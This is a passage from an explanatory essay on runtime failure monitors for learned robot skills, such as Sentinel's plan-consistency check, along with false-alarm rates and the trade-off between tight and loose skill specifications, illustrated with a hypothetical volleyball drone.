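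Designers can't anticipate every failure, so some systems monitor the robot while it works. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one such monitor, Sentinel, for robots that plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the beginning and then plan again. Each plan overlaps in time with the next, and if the overlapping parts repeatedly conflict, the robot is probably behaving erratically.

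Sentinel adds up these disagreements and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. A separate model uses video to check whether the robot is making progress, because a robot can also do the wrong thing consistently. In tests where a physical robot pushed a chair, the two checks together caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar behaviour can also flag useful discoveries. When Agia changed the size and shape of a box that two simulated robots had to close, the robots still succeeded 41 percent of the time. Three monitors that detect unfamiliar camera images raised an alarm in every successful run. The check for disagreement between plans raised one in only 7 percent of the successful runs, and it caught 99 percent of the failures.

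A monitor that looks for unfamiliar states might therefore stop a drone in the middle of a successful somersault. A check on whether its successive plans agree might let it continue, since they can stay consistent throughout a well-practised flip. But the volleyball skills output only the next rotor command, so there are no overlapping plans to compare.

The threshold limits false alarms only in runs like those used to set it, and it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch a failure. False alarms also add up along a chain. If three skills each have a monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and the alarms are independent, about 14 percent of successful runs will trigger at least one. After an alarm, the robot needs a safe skill that can start from its current state. Stopping the rotors of a tilted drone, for example, would make it fall.

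Sentinel detects failures as they happen. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to warn of them earlier, using a monitor that predicts the outcome of a proposed action and estimates the risk of failure before the robot acts. *RoboMonitor* (2026) tracks which phase of a task the robot is in and whether it has finished, which could help a high-level policy decide when to hand over to the next skill.

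A network's internal activity may provide another warning sign. In the parkour system of Chen and colleagues, versions that had not practised switching between skills stayed in the activity pattern associated with walking, even in front of an obstacle. In versions that had practised, the activity moved into the pattern for climbing or vaulting. A monitor could check for that change, although the team used it only to explain the failures.

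All of these monitors check for signs of failure or a lack of progress, so none would report that Set had started sending the ball over the net if the team kept winning points that way.

### Tight and loose specifications

A strict limit can improve or worsen a chain, depending on what its other skills can do. In the earlier invented example, the drone's reward for striking the ball favoured a flip. A tilt limit that forces an upright strike would raise the score for the whole task by 1.8 points with the weaker recovery skill, but lower it by 1.8 with the better one. A designer who sets the limit before training the recovery skill will never see the higher score that the flip earns with the better recovery skill.

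Haarnoja and colleagues prefer to predefine as few skills as possible, to allow unscripted movements such as their soccer robot's fast pivot. Zhang and colleagues also welcome unplanned behaviour, including the front flip.

Gigliotti and colleagues argue for the opposite arrangement, with many narrow skills that engineers freeze and test separately. If policies that connect the skills could make every switch safe, a planner with inspectable rules could choose the order, and engineers could check in advance what the robot would do. The losses that Peng and colleagues measured support freezing, at least for skills that already work well. But freezing a skill only stops its network from changing and doesn't show what it has already learned, so a frozen skill can contain a somersault as easily as a retrained one.

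Designers who leave a skill loosely specified have to find out what it does by watching it. A behaviour that occurs in 1 percent of runs has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in about 300 runs, the number that Neary and colleagues used to estimate a success rate. But if engineers record only whether each run succeeded, they will miss a somersault in a successful run. Recording the greatest tilt, the distance travelled and the peak force on each joint would take little effort. If one of these figures rose suddenly after retraining, an engineer would know which videos to watch, even if nobody had anticipated a somersault.
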